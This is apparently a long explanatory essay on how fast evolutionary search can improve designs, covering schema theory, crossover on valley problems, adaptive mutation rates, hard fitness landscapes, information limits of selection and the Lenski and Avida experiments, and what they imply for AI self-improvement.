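Lehre chose the problem to be hard for evolution and gave the model a definition of it, so the result shows how much knowing a problem's structure can help, but not how often a designer will know it. Twelve of 15 runs with frontier models ended with a verified bound, but one of those bounds, for a graph problem, was no better than that of random guessing. When Lehre asked Fable 5.1 for an algorithm and proof for the ring problem without the intermediate stages, it returned random search.

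### Schemata and building blocks

These results for mutation leave open what crossover adds. Holland's answer starts from schemata, which are patterns such as 1\*\*0\*1, where an asterisk stands for either bit. His schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many strings will match a pattern in the next generation:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · [f(H, t) / f̄(t)] · [1 − p_c · d(H)/(L − 1) − p_m · o(H)]

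- H is the schema, and m(H, t) is the number of strings in generation t that match it. E[m(H, t+1)] is the expected number one generation later.
- f(H, t) is the average score of the matching strings, and f̄(t) is the average score of the whole population.
- p_c is the probability that a pair of parents crosses over, and p_m is the probability that mutation flips a given bit.
- L is the length of the strings, so there are L − 1 places to cut.
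- d(H), the defining length, is the distance between the first and last fixed positions of the schema. The order o(H) is the number of fixed positions.

The ratio of scores is the selection rule from the earlier worked example. The last bracket is a lower bound on the chance that the pattern survives crossover and mutation.

The pattern 1\*\*0\*1 has fixed bits in positions 1, 4 and 6, so its defining length is 5. A six-bit string has five cutting points, and all five fall inside the pattern. The pattern 101\*\*\* also has three fixed bits, but its defining length is 2, so only two of the five cuts can break it. With a crossover probability of 0.7 and a mutation rate of 0.001, the survival bound is 1 − 0.7 − 0.003 = 0.297 for the long pattern and 1 − 0.28 − 0.003 = 0.717 for the short one. The long pattern is therefore guaranteed to spread only if its score is at least about 3.4 times the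 average, compared with about 1.4 times for the short one.

The theorem overstates the damage from crossover because it counts every cut inside a pattern as a loss. If the other parent is a random string, it will often supply the missing bits by chance. Crossover with such a parent leaves neither child with the long pattern in 37.5% of cases and neither with the short one in 15%, so the long pattern is still two and a half times as likely to be lost. Crossover at random points therefore works better when the parts that depend on one another lie close together.

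Holland and others used the schema theorem to develop the building block hypothesis, which is that genetic algorithms work by finding short, high-scoring patterns and combining them into longer ones through crossover. The theorem does not prove this. It holds for every problem, including those on which genetic algorithms do badly, so it cannot by itself explain why they succeed on others. It also covers only one generation, and the ratio of a pattern's average score to the population's average changes as the population does.

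Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed the Royal Road functions to show crossover assembling building blocks. One version divided a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits. Each block of all ones added 8 points to the score, and an incomplete block added nothing. According to Mitchell's textbook, a genetic algorithm with 128 strings took 61,334 trials on average to complete all eight blocks, while a hill climber took 6,179. The hill climber kept a single string, flipped one random bit at a time and accepted any result that was no worse.

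The experimenters traced the failure to hitchhiking. When a string first completed a block, selection filled the population with copies of the whole string. The zeros in its other blocks spread too, displacing useful material there. Extra rewards for completing neighboring blocks, which should have made the search easier, slowed the genetic algorithm further.

Mitchell and her colleagues also calculated how well crossover could have done. A random string completes a given block with probability 1/256. An ideal algorithm would draw random strings, save each completed block and combine the blocks without loss. Because it searches for all eight blocks in parallel, it would need about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or 696 trials. The hill climber has to divide its flips among the blocks, which makes it about nine times slower. Crossover therefore had building blocks to combine, but ordinary selection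 destroyed the variety it needed. An engineer who keeps a library of tested components comes much closer to the ideal algorithm than an ordinary genetic algorithm does.

### When crossover crosses valleys

Crossover can help far more on the valley problem. Suppose n = 100 and k = 4, and two parents at the edge of the valley have their zeros in different places. Exactly one parent has a one at each of eight positions, and both have ones everywhere else. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent with equal odds, so the child gets all eight ones with probability (1/2)⁸, or 1/256. The mutation that follows leaves the child intact about 37% of the time, so the pair needs about 700 attempts, compared with 260 million for mutation alone.

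Such a pair is hard to get. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved more than 25 years ago that a genetic algorithm could solve Jump in a number of trials on the order of 4ᵏ times a fixed power of n. But Opris and Antipov (2026) explain in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* that the proof required crossover to be extremely rare, so that mutation had time to spread the population out. For a standard algorithm with frequent crossover, the best known bound is about nᵏ⁻¹, which is only a factor of n better.

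Opris and Antipov analyzed an algorithm that regularly picks the two most different strings as parents. Mutation occasionally creates a pair of strings that is further apart than any earlier pair. Crossover of distant parents then produces more pairs at that distance, so the population is unlikely to lose its diversity before mutation increases it again. This contradicts the common belief that crossover only reduces diversity.

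| Algorithm on Jump | Order of the number of trials | n = 100, k = 4 | n = 10,000, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation only | nᵏ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Standard genetic algorithm | nᵏ⁻¹ (main term of the upper bound) | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| Most distant parents | k·4ᵏ·n·log₂ n (upper bound) | 7 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| Best possible for a large class of evolutionary algorithms | 4ᵏ + n·log₂ n | 900 | 1.3 × 10⁵ |

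The numbers omit constant factors because the bounds don't specify them, so only large differences are meaningful. The bound for choosing distant parents is not clearly better than the standard bound at n = 100, but at n = 10,000 they differ by a factor of several thousand.

These theorems show that random recombination can be useful. A population can hold several partial solutions, and crossover can join them without any information about why they work. But Jump is unusually favorable to crossover because it has many equally good strings at the edge of the valley. With n = 100 and k = 4 there are about 3.9 million, one for each placement of the four zeros. If every member of the population had the same four bits wrong, crossover could never fix them, because neither parent would have the right bits to pass on.

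Jump also ends as soon as crossover succeeds. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that this avoids a central problem, since using crossover normally reduces diversity. In a simplified model in that paper, spreading one new gene through the population halves the total diversity. A system that has to cross one valley after another would need to rebuild its diversity each time, or keep old versions in an archive, as software developers do.

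### Algorithms that adjust their own mutation

All these algorithms keep the mutation rate fixed. Letting it change is the simplest way for an evolutionary algorithm to modify its own method of improvement, and mathematicians can say fairly precisely how much this helps.

LeadingOnes is a problem whose score is the number of correct bits before the first wrong one. If i bits are correct, a mutation improves the score only if it flips the next bit and leaves the first i unchanged, which happens with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ at mutation rate p. The best rate is 1/(i + 1), so the algorithm should flip many bits early on and fewer as i grows. For n = 100, this reduces the expected number of trials by about one fifth, from about 8,600 at the fixed rate of 1/n to about 6,800. Claude Opus 5.5 produced almost the same rule, 1/(i + 2), when Lehre gave it this problem.

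Tuning the mutation rate helps more when the search has to cross a valley. The best rate for flipping four particular bits out of 100 is 4/100, which reduces the wait from 260 million trials to about 20 million. The same rate would make the last step of OneMax five times slower, so an algorithm benefits from changing its rate during a run. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) reports that higher or more variable rates can reduce the time by a factor that depends on k, but for any fixed k the time still grows as nᵏ.

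The general reason for such limits is that the mutation rate controls how many bits flip but not which ones. The lower bound of order n log n on OneMax holds for every unbiased way of mutating a single parent, however the algorithm chooses its rate, so adapting the rate can only improve the constant factor.

Adapting the step size helps more when the settings are continuous, such as the lengths and angles of a machine part. Rechenberg's evolution strategies add a random amount to each setting. His one-fifth rule makes the steps longer when more than a fifth of trials succeed and shorter when fewer do. On a smooth, bowl-shaped problem, an algorithm with a fixed step size practically stops once the remaining distance is much shorter than a step, because nearly every trial overshoots. With the rule, the steps shrink along with the distance, and each halving of the distance takes about the same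 number of trials. The advantage over fixed steps therefore grows without limit as the required precision increases. But the pace does not accelerate, because with n settings a random direction is nearly at right angles to the target. One trial typically shortens the distance by at most a fraction of order 1/n, whatever the step size.

The benefit of changing the improver thus ranges from a saving of one fifth to steady progress where the search would otherwise stall, and it doesn't lead to runaway growth in any of these cases. These results don't rule out runaway growth in an AI that can rewrite its whole search method, since such an AI could add the memory and deduction that blind mutation lacks. But we can't predict much about how fast a system will improve just from knowing that it changes its own improver.

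*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* found that mutation rates on rugged fitness landscapes typically evolved to levels too low for long-term progress. Selection favored low rates because high rates produce harmful mutations immediately, while any benefit from crossing a fitness valley comes much later. According to the paper, programmers who let algorithms evolve their own mutation rates had success on toy problems but were often disappointed on complex ones. An AI project that judges new versions of its improver by their next few results could likewise reject versions that would do better in the long run.

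### Landscapes without a quick route to any peak

So far the difficulty has been crossing a valley between a good design and a better one, but selection can also be very slow to reach a local peak, a design that no single change improves. Kaznatcheev (2013) proved this in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, contradicting biologists' long-held assumption that populations reach some local peak quickly.

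On a landscape of n genes with two variants each, a population reaches the peak in at most n uphill steps if no change ever reverses the effect of another. Where such reversals occur, which is called sign epistasis, the route can be much longer, even if there is only one peak. Kaznatcheev's thesis, *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology* (2020), describes a landscape with six genes on which a population that always adopts the fittest available mutant takes 14 steps to the peak, although a two-step uphill route exists. The number of steps this population takes roughly doubles with every two genes added. With 120 genes it is about 2 × 10¹⁸, which at one step per second would take longer than the age of the universe. Foresight would be decisive here, because a search with knowledge of the landscape could take a short uphill route.

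Other landscapes have no short uphill route. Kaznatcheev used the NK model, in which the fitness contribution of each of n genes depends on its own state and the states of K others. He showed that for K = 2 there are landscapes and starting points from which every uphill path to any peak takes a number of steps exponential in n. Even perfect choices among the available improvements would not avoid this. A faster search would have to leave the uphill path, by crossing valleys or changing many genes at once.

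A designer can do that, and sometimes it is enough. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, constructed landscapes where every uphill path from a certain start is exponentially long, yet the interactions among the parts form a narrow chain. A program that is given the interactions can work along the chain, recording at each point the best total score so far for each setting of the few parts that still affect the rest. With four two-valued parts at a time, it has only 16 combinations to check at each point, and it finds the highest peak in time proportional to the length of the chain. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (2026) proves that step-by-step improvement is also slow on another family of problems that other algorithms solve quickly.

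The designer may be no better off when interactions are denser. Finding a local peak in the NK model with K = 2 is PLS-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in PLS, a large class of local search problems. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, every fast procedure fails to find even a local peak on some landscapes. This applies to sexual reproduction, individual learning and any procedure that might yet evolve. It also applies to an AI with a complete description of the landscape, if the AI runs on ordinary computers for a feasible time.

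That belief is unproved, and a recent case gives reason for caution. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption researchers had used since 1999 to show that many problems were hard. The refutation does not settle whether PLS problems have fast solutions, and Kaznatcheev's theorem about uphill paths needs no such assumption. A method that is fast in the mathematical sense also may not be useful in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that the refuting algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

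It is also unclear how common hard landscapes are. The theorems concern the worst cases, and Kaznatcheev leaves it to experiments to determine how often these occur in nature. In one yeast gene he discusses, none of the 981 single mutations tested improved on the natural version, which suggests that the landscape is easy and the gene is already at a peak. In another, two of 207 single mutations were significantly better, so that gene is not at a peak and its landscape may be hard. He expects hard cases to be rare among randomly generated landscapes if they are drawn in the usual way, but to make up a significant share if landscapes with simpler descriptions are more likely to be drawn. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the space of AI designs.

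A designer can also change the landscape. Engineers often divide a system into modules so that few parts interact, which can turn a dense network into something closer to Kaznatcheev and Volgering's chain.

Kaznatcheev proves that even on a hard landscape, a population that always adopts the fittest mutant fairly quickly reaches a design that no single change improves by more than, say, 1%. Exhausting the last tiny improvements takes exponentially long. On his hard landscapes, the relative gain at step t falls roughly as 1/t. If the gains are exactly 1/t, the product (1 + 1/1)(1 + 1/2)…(1 + 1/t) equals t + 1, so fitness after t steps is t + 1 times its starting value. Fitness then grows by the same amount at every step, neither levelling off nor exploding, for as long as the pattern lasts. Faster growth would require taking the steps faster or searching in a different way.

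## How much information selection can add in a generation

The last section covered how many trials a search needs on a given problem. Biologists have also looked for a limit on how much information selection can add in a generation, whatever the problem, based on how many offspring a species can produce. If that limit is very low, nearly any designer would beat evolution, and we could infer little from evolution's slowness about how fast an AI could improve.

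A review essay in Inference credits the first such limit to J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of mathematical population genetics. For a new gene variant to replace an old one, its carriers must leave more offspring than those without it. The number of offspring a species can produce therefore limits how many replacements can happen at once.

### The one-bit limit

Robert Worden turned this idea into a limit on information in 1995, and his postscript, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), restates it. He measures information by how far a species' traits have narrowed. If a population goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, the species has gained one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit.

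If each pair has b offspring on average, Worden's limit on the long-term gain is about

log₂(b/2) bits per generation.

The reasoning is simplest for asexual reproduction. In a stable population, two of every b offspring survive to reproduce, so the share of any one type can grow at most b/2-fold in a generation. With four offspring, the share can at most double. At that rate, a type that starts as one in 1,024 needs about ten generations to take over, and the species gains ten bits (log₂ 1,024), or one per generation. With 16 offspring, the limit is three bits per generation. Worden argued, without claiming a rigorous proof, that sexual reproduction does not raise this limit. Because the limit covers all of a species' traits together, he concluded that any one part of the body typically gains only a small fraction of a bit per generation.

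### The 25-megabyte calculation

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, used the one-bit limit to argue that even 3.85 billion years of evolution need not add up to more than human intelligence can achieve. He calculated how much useful DNA selection can protect from copying errors:

1. Mammals undergo roughly one bit of selection per generation, equivalent to removing half of the offspring.
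2. Each harmful mutation costs about one death, however mild it is. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 carriers before one of them dies of it.
3. Copying introduces about one error per 10⁸ bases (letters of DNA) per generation. A genome with 10⁸ meaningful bases therefore picks up about one harmful mutation each time, which he took to be as many as one bit of selection could remove.
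4. Each base is one of four letters, which is two bits, so 10⁸ bases hold 2 × 10⁸ bits, or 25 megabytes.

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases, so about 97% of it would have to be meaningless. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted the testable prediction that no organism should have more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, report that in at least 7% of the human genome, or about 49 megabytes, small changes typically reduce fitness. Rough inputs could explain this twofold mismatch, but the simulations revealed a more serious problem.

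Yudkowsky wrote the first simulation to check the argument. Each pair had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. With an error probability of 0.1 per bit, one bit of selection should have protected 10 bits, but it protected 20. The programmer Wei Dai then ran a faster version with 1,000 individuals of 1,000 bits each. At an error probability of 0.005, the limit should have been 200 bits, but the population kept about 947. Dai found that the number of protected bits grew with the inverse square of the error rate, whereas the argument implied a simple inverse. Yudkowsky added a warning to his post and withdrew the calculation, though he still thought evolution had some limit of this kind.

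### Why one death can remove many mutations

A summary of the dispute on the forum LessWrong places the mistake between the second and third steps. Even if harmful mutations can be removed only through deaths, one death can remove many of them. Dai gave the example of two parents who each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. Of their four children, two have 110 good genes and two have 90. If the two worse children die, each survivor has 10 fewer bad genes than either parent, although selection has removed only half of the children.

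The general argument balances new mutations against the ones selection removes:

1. Suppose individuals carry n harmful mutations on average. If recombination scatters these independently, the number varies from one individual to another with a standard deviation of about √n.
2. In a bell curve, the average of the better half is about 0.8 standard deviations from the overall average. If only the fitter half breeds, the average number of harmful mutations falls by about 0.8√n.
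3. Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per individual in each generation. The population is in balance when U = 0.8√n, so n is about 1.6U².

In Dai's run, U was about 5, so the formula gives roughly 40 spoiled bits, compared with 53 in the simulation. Its figure is a little low because selection narrows the spread. For a genome of L positions with error rate μ, U is Lμ and the spoiled fraction is about 1.6Lμ². That fraction stays small if L is well below 1/μ², which is Dai's inverse square.

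If all 3 × 10⁹ bases of the human genome mattered, each copy would pick up about 30 harmful mutations, and mutation and selection would balance at about 1,400 harmful mutations per genome, a negligible share of the bases. Copying errors therefore don't rule out a human genome in which every base matters, but they don't show that we have one either. The calculation also assumes that selection removes exactly the less fit half of the population, and real selection is much less thorough.

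Exceeding the one-bit limit in this way depends on recombination. If two parents each carry one harmful mutation, in different places, some of their children will carry both and some neither. Selection can then remove two mutations with one death, while the children with neither survive. In an asexual line, a descendant almost never has fewer harmful mutations than its ancestor. When a commenter reran Yudkowsky's program without sex, the population protected 6 bits at an error rate of 0.1 and 12 or 13 at 0.05, roughly in inverse proportion to the error rate.

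### MacKay's square root

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay had reached a similar conclusion about the speed of improvement. In his model, fitness is the number of good bits in a genome of G bits, as in OneMax. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. MacKay found that fitness rises by up to roughly one good bit per generation through mutation alone, but by on the order of √G good bits through recombination.

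In a random starting population of G-bit genomes, the average genome has G/2 good bits, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or about 0.4√G bits. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' bits, which leaves the average unchanged but restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain about as much again.

For G = 10⁸, √G is 10,000, so with the factor of 0.4 the first generation gains about 4,000 good bits. The gains shrink as good bits become nearly universal, but the whole process takes only about 2√G, or 20,000, generations. This requires a population large enough not to lose many good bits by chance.

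Mutation alone is much slower because it lowers average fitness while creating the variation that selection acts on. Suppose three quarters of the bits are good and mutation flips m bits in each child. Most flips hit good bits, so the average number of good bits falls by m/2. Once the population has settled down, keeping the fitter half raises that average by about √m. The net gain, √m − m/2, peaks at half a bit when m = 1, however long the genome is. Even with the best mutation rate throughout, going from half good to all good takes about 10⁸ generations.

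### Good bits and bits of information

Dai used an exam to illustrate how a single round of selection could fix 4,000 bits while supplying only one bit of information. Alice has to answer 100 true-or-false questions on a subject she knows nothing about. Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If he tells her whether most answers are true or false, and she gives that answer every time, it rises to about 54, though she doesn't know which of her answers are right.

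Counting good bits is therefore different from measuring information. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, proposed a way to measure it using a thought experiment. Alice is a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by selectively breeding flies and releasing them. Bob catches a single fly, sequences its genome and tries to work out what she was selecting for. The amount he can learn about this from the genome is the information that selection has put into it.

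If each of G positions is good with probability p = ½ + d, and d is small, one genome contains about 2.9·G·d² bits of information. Applying this to MacKay's model with G = 10⁸ gives:

| Generations of selection | Good bits gained | Information in one genome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 40,000 | 46 bits |
| 100 | 400,000 | 4,600 bits |
| About 20,000 | 50 million | 100 million bits |

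With recombination, the first generation stays within the one-bit limit, but the total after ten generations is well above ten bits, and the average over the whole process is about 5,000 bits per generation. With mutation alone, gaining the same 100 million bits takes about 100 million generations, so the one-bit limit is about right for asexual populations in this model.

Watkins also calculated how much information a population can keep when copying errors erode it. With recombination, the maximum grows as 1/u², where u is the error rate. Without recombination, it grows only as (log N)/u, where N is the size of the population. An asexual population could in theory match a sexual one by being larger, but the size required grows exponentially with 1/u and is already impossibly large at an error rate of one in a thousand.

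The extra information comes from the number of individuals that selection judges. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k · N · C.

Here k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents of each child. C is the cost of selection, which measures how much fitness varies in the population. If the fitter half breeds, C is one bit. This limit allows C bits for each parent chosen, whereas the older limits in effect allowed C bits for the whole population. For a sexual population of 10,000 in which the fitter half breeds, the limit is 20,000 bits per generation.

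A population comes close to this limit only if selection on each position is weak. If only carriers of one new variant can breed, the variant takes over in a single generation, but every choice of a parent adds the same information, so the population gains no more than it would from one choice. When selection acts weakly on thousands of positions at once, the choices add different information. According to Hledík and colleagues, earlier limits were so strict because the models behind them left out chance, which made those models equivalent to the case of very strong selection.

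Under the new limit, a population of 10,000 could in principle specify 10% of the human genome in about a million generations, with a selection cost of only 0.03 bits. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changes in its direction could have undone earlier gains.

### When effects interact

Worden replied in 2022 that MacKay's model applies to no living species because adding up the effects of separate bits is too unrealistic. A protein works only if its chain of amino acids folds properly, which depends on the whole chain. In a series of chemical reactions, one failed enzyme can stop the whole series, so the effects of the enzymes multiply.

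MacKay's result still holds when the effects of good bits multiply instead of adding. If every good bit raises fitness by 1%, individuals with more good bits still rank higher, so the fitter half contains the same individuals as when the effects add. Worden himself reports that MacKay also tried making fitness depend on products of pairs of bits, and the √G result survived. The objection is much stronger when a change helps in one genome and harms in another, or when a part is useless until others are in place, as in Yudkowsky's example of the eye. Recombination then puts many bits where they don't help and breaks up combinations that work, which is the loss the schema theorem describes.

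Peck and Waxman use the NK model from the previous section to compare a genome whose sites don't interact with one where every site interacts with every other. Their example is a bacterium with 5,000,000 DNA sites. The population starts from a random genome and accepts one beneficial mutation at a time. Without interactions, it reaches the best possible genome after changing about three quarters of the sites, or 3.75 million. With full interaction, it gets stuck on a local peak after about 17 changes. Recombination would not help, because a mixture of two good genomes is then no better on average than a random genome.

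At that local peak, a change to any site would reduce fitness, even though selection acted on almost none of them. A system can therefore depend on all of its details even if most were never selected. This is also a reason not to treat the 49 megabytes of sensitive human DNA as a measure of the information selection has added.

Worden gives the example of a new organ that requires 40 bits of information and raises fitness by 20%. Since 40 bits will almost never arise together by chance, he divides the change into ten steps of four bits, each worth 2%. A variant that starts in one in 16 individuals and has a 2% advantage takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten such steps take 1,300 generations, so selection adds 0.03 bits per generation. Worden could think of no way for sex to speed up the spread of a variant.

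Sex lets many variants spread at the same time, so no single variant has to spread faster. If the ten steps are independent, they can all happen within the same 130 generations, together adding 0.3 bits per generation. A thousand independent steps of this size would add about 30 bits per generation, although individuals would differ in expected offspring by only about 30%. But if each step is useful only after the previous one, they have to happen in order, and Worden's slow rate is about right.

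Random recombination can therefore greatly raise the limit on how much information selection can add per generation when genetic effects add up, but it raises the limit much less when they interact. Real genomes fall between these two cases, and experiments comparing sexual and asexual yeast give a rough idea of where.

### When the improver learns why a design failed

In Watkins's thought experiment, the prison rules don't let Alice edit the flies' genomes. If they did, she could write a message as long as the genome in a single generation. AI developers can edit their designs directly, and so can an AI with access to its own code. But Alice already knows her message, whereas an improver usually faces a hidden target, as in the last section. Direct editing therefore removes the limit on writing information into a design but not the limit on obtaining it.

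A test that a program either passes or fails gives at most one bit of information, no matter how intelligent the improver is. Suppose one line of a 1,000-line program is faulty, and every line is equally likely to be the one. An improver that learns only whether a chosen set of lines contains the fault needs about ten tests to find it (log₂ 1,000). An error message that names the line gives the same ten bits in one test. Some agents compare several failures before they edit their own code, which can give them more information from the same tests.

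The improver may also have relevant knowledge before the first test. A language model has learned from its training data what usually causes many kinds of faults, so it may need only one or two more bits of information to choose between the likely causes. The current project doesn't have to gather that training information again. Mutation isn't guided by such knowledge, although a species does inherit the results of past selection.

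Two other parts of the biological limit mostly disappear in software. The number of offspring no longer matters, since a computer can copy a successful design as often as needed. Copying is also almost error-free, so an AI project doesn't have to use most of its selection to preserve what it already has. It still has to repeat old tests, because a new change can break something that used to work.

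Interactions remain a problem for any improver that judges only whole designs. If two training runs differ in fifty ways, their final scores show which run did better but not which changes helped. Selection can also use up a population's variety, as it did on the Royal Road functions, and Hledík and colleagues note that selecting too strongly reduces long-run gains.

We don't think the biological speed limit is good evidence for or against fast self-improvement in AI. The one-bit version understates what a sexual population can do, so it exaggerates the advantage of a designer. A designer that learns why things fail can gain more from each test, but how much more depends on the feedback and on what it already knows. Bits also don't measure usefulness. Choosing the right one of eight training methods takes only three bits but may improve an AI more than thousands of bits used to set minor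 options.

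## Experiments with microbes and digital organisms

The calculations so far rest on assumptions about how often mutations help and how their effects combine. Biologists can check some of these assumptions by letting microbes evolve in the laboratory and freezing samples along the way for later comparison. They can record every mutation when the evolving organisms are programs that copy themselves.

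### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid that contains a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. They reproduce asexually and do not exchange genes. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* (2026), the experiment is still running.

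To measure fitness, the experimenters grow evolved bacteria together with a reference strain and divide one growth rate by the other. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two curves that earlier work had fitted to the first 50,000 generations:

w = 1 + 0.7007 · t / (t + 4431)

w = (0.00515 · t + 1)^0.0950

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The upper curve levels off at 1.70, while the lower one, a power law, rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

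| Generation | Curve with a limit | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 286,000 | 1.69 | 2.00 |

The team then ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples of nine populations from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The curve with a limit predicted a gain of 1.3% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, so there was no sign of a limit.

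This curve shows that an improver that stays nearly constant can keep finding improvements, but more and more slowly. Under the power law, fitness rises by 46% in the first 10,000 generations and by only 1.7% between generations 50,000 and 60,000. Late in the run, each doubling of the generation count adds about 6.8% to fitness. To keep improving at a steady rate in calendar time, the population would have to go through generations twice as fast after every 6.8% gain.

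That percentage depends on the measure of fitness, so it does not carry over to AI. *The stagnation paradox* points out that higher fitness in this experiment does not mean faster growth in isolation. When grown separately, the evolved populations yield fewer but larger cells than the ancestor. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, warn that common measures of fitness give different results, which can affect the conclusions. The general shape of the curve may be less specific to bacteria, since Wiser (2015) found the same kind of power law in Avida, a system of self-copying programs.

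The cause of the slowdown is less clear. In the model behind the power law, beneficial mutations help less in genomes that are already fit, and lineages with different beneficial mutations compete. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing curve alone is hardly enough to distinguish between models, including some in which mutations do not interact. A population might slow because it uses up the most valuable mutations first.

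### A hundredfold more mutations

Some of the populations evolved a change in the process that was improving them. Defects in DNA repair raised the mutation rate about a hundredfold in three of the nine populations that Lenski and Wiser's team measured. These three were fitter than the other six at every time point tested.

The advantage was modest, however. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the three populations gained an average of 5.9% and the other six 4.7%, and with so few populations the difference could be due to chance. Most of the extra mutations do not help, and in asexual bacteria the useful ones compete with one another instead of combining. A hundredfold increase in mutations therefore did not make improvement anywhere near a hundred times faster.

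One population later lowered its mutation rate partway back toward its original level. Selection may favor a partial reduction, according to The LTEE, a website about the experiment. Halving the rate halves the harm from mutations, but the bacteria still produce about 50 times as many beneficial ones as at the original rate. Biologists still debate whether natural selection adjusts mutation rates adaptively in general, as *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* notes.

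### The late arrival of citrate use

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of glucose. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes how one population acquired this ability after 31,500 generations, or about 15 years. None of the other eleven populations had done so by generation 60,000.

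The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. A mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed one copy of the gene next to a control sequence that is active in oxygen. This allowed only weak use of citrate. Further mutations, including one that activated a second transport gene, allowed full use by generation 33,000.

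When researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples in earlier experiments, the ability to use citrate evolved again only rarely, and only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. To find out why, Leon and colleagues inserted the activated citrate gene into strains from different stages and measured its effect on fitness.

| Strains from the line that led to citrate use | Effect of the activated gene on fitness |
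|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% |
| Strains from about 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% |
| Strains from 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4%, not clearly different from zero |
| Strains from 29,000 generations onward | +2.4% |

At the start, the gene would have helped slightly, but mutations that improved growth on glucose helped much more and would have outcompeted it. By generation 10,000, some of the accumulated mutations had made the gene harmful, creating a fitness valley. Later mutations removed the valley. By then, progress on glucose had also slowed enough that a 2.4% advantage could compete.

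A shortage of mutations is unlikely to explain the delay. Lenski notes in a set of slides that each population has had billions of mutations, while a genome of about five million letters allows only about 15 million single-letter changes. The difficulty was getting the right changes in an order that selection would allow.

Other researchers took no more than eight weeks to obtain *E. coli* that live on citrate, by starving the bacteria with citrate available. Under those conditions, the activated gene is useful in any genome, and mutations that improve glucose use don't compete with it. Changing the selection conditions saved far more time than the hundredfold increase in mutation rate seems to have saved.

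### Complex functions in digital organisms

Yudkowsky argued, using the eye as an example, that a complex organ evolves only if each step toward it is an advantage. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested this idea in Avida, where each organism is a program, initially 50 instructions long, that copies itself with occasional errors. A population of 3,600 programs competes for processing time, and programs get more of it by computing logic functions. The ancestor could compute none of these functions.

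The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The programs have only one built-in logic operation, and EQU requires at least five uses of it. Performing EQU multiplied a program's supply of processing time by 32, while each of eight simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
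| All except one or two simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it because the simpler functions it builds on earned no reward, so selection did not preserve them. They did not lack trials, since they tested 21.5 million designs on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations also rewarded for simpler functions. No particular simpler function was essential, though. The experimenters removed the rewards for one or two of them in all 36 possible combinations, and EQU evolved at least once in each case.

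In one population that the experimenters traced in detail, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic step. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that genome. When the experimenters reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Blind search can therefore cross a narrow fitness valley if the second mutation arrives before selection removes the first.

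The experimenters anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment toward success by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires them. This is a fair answer, but we can't infer from the result how often useful intermediate steps exist in nature or in a set of AI benchmarks.

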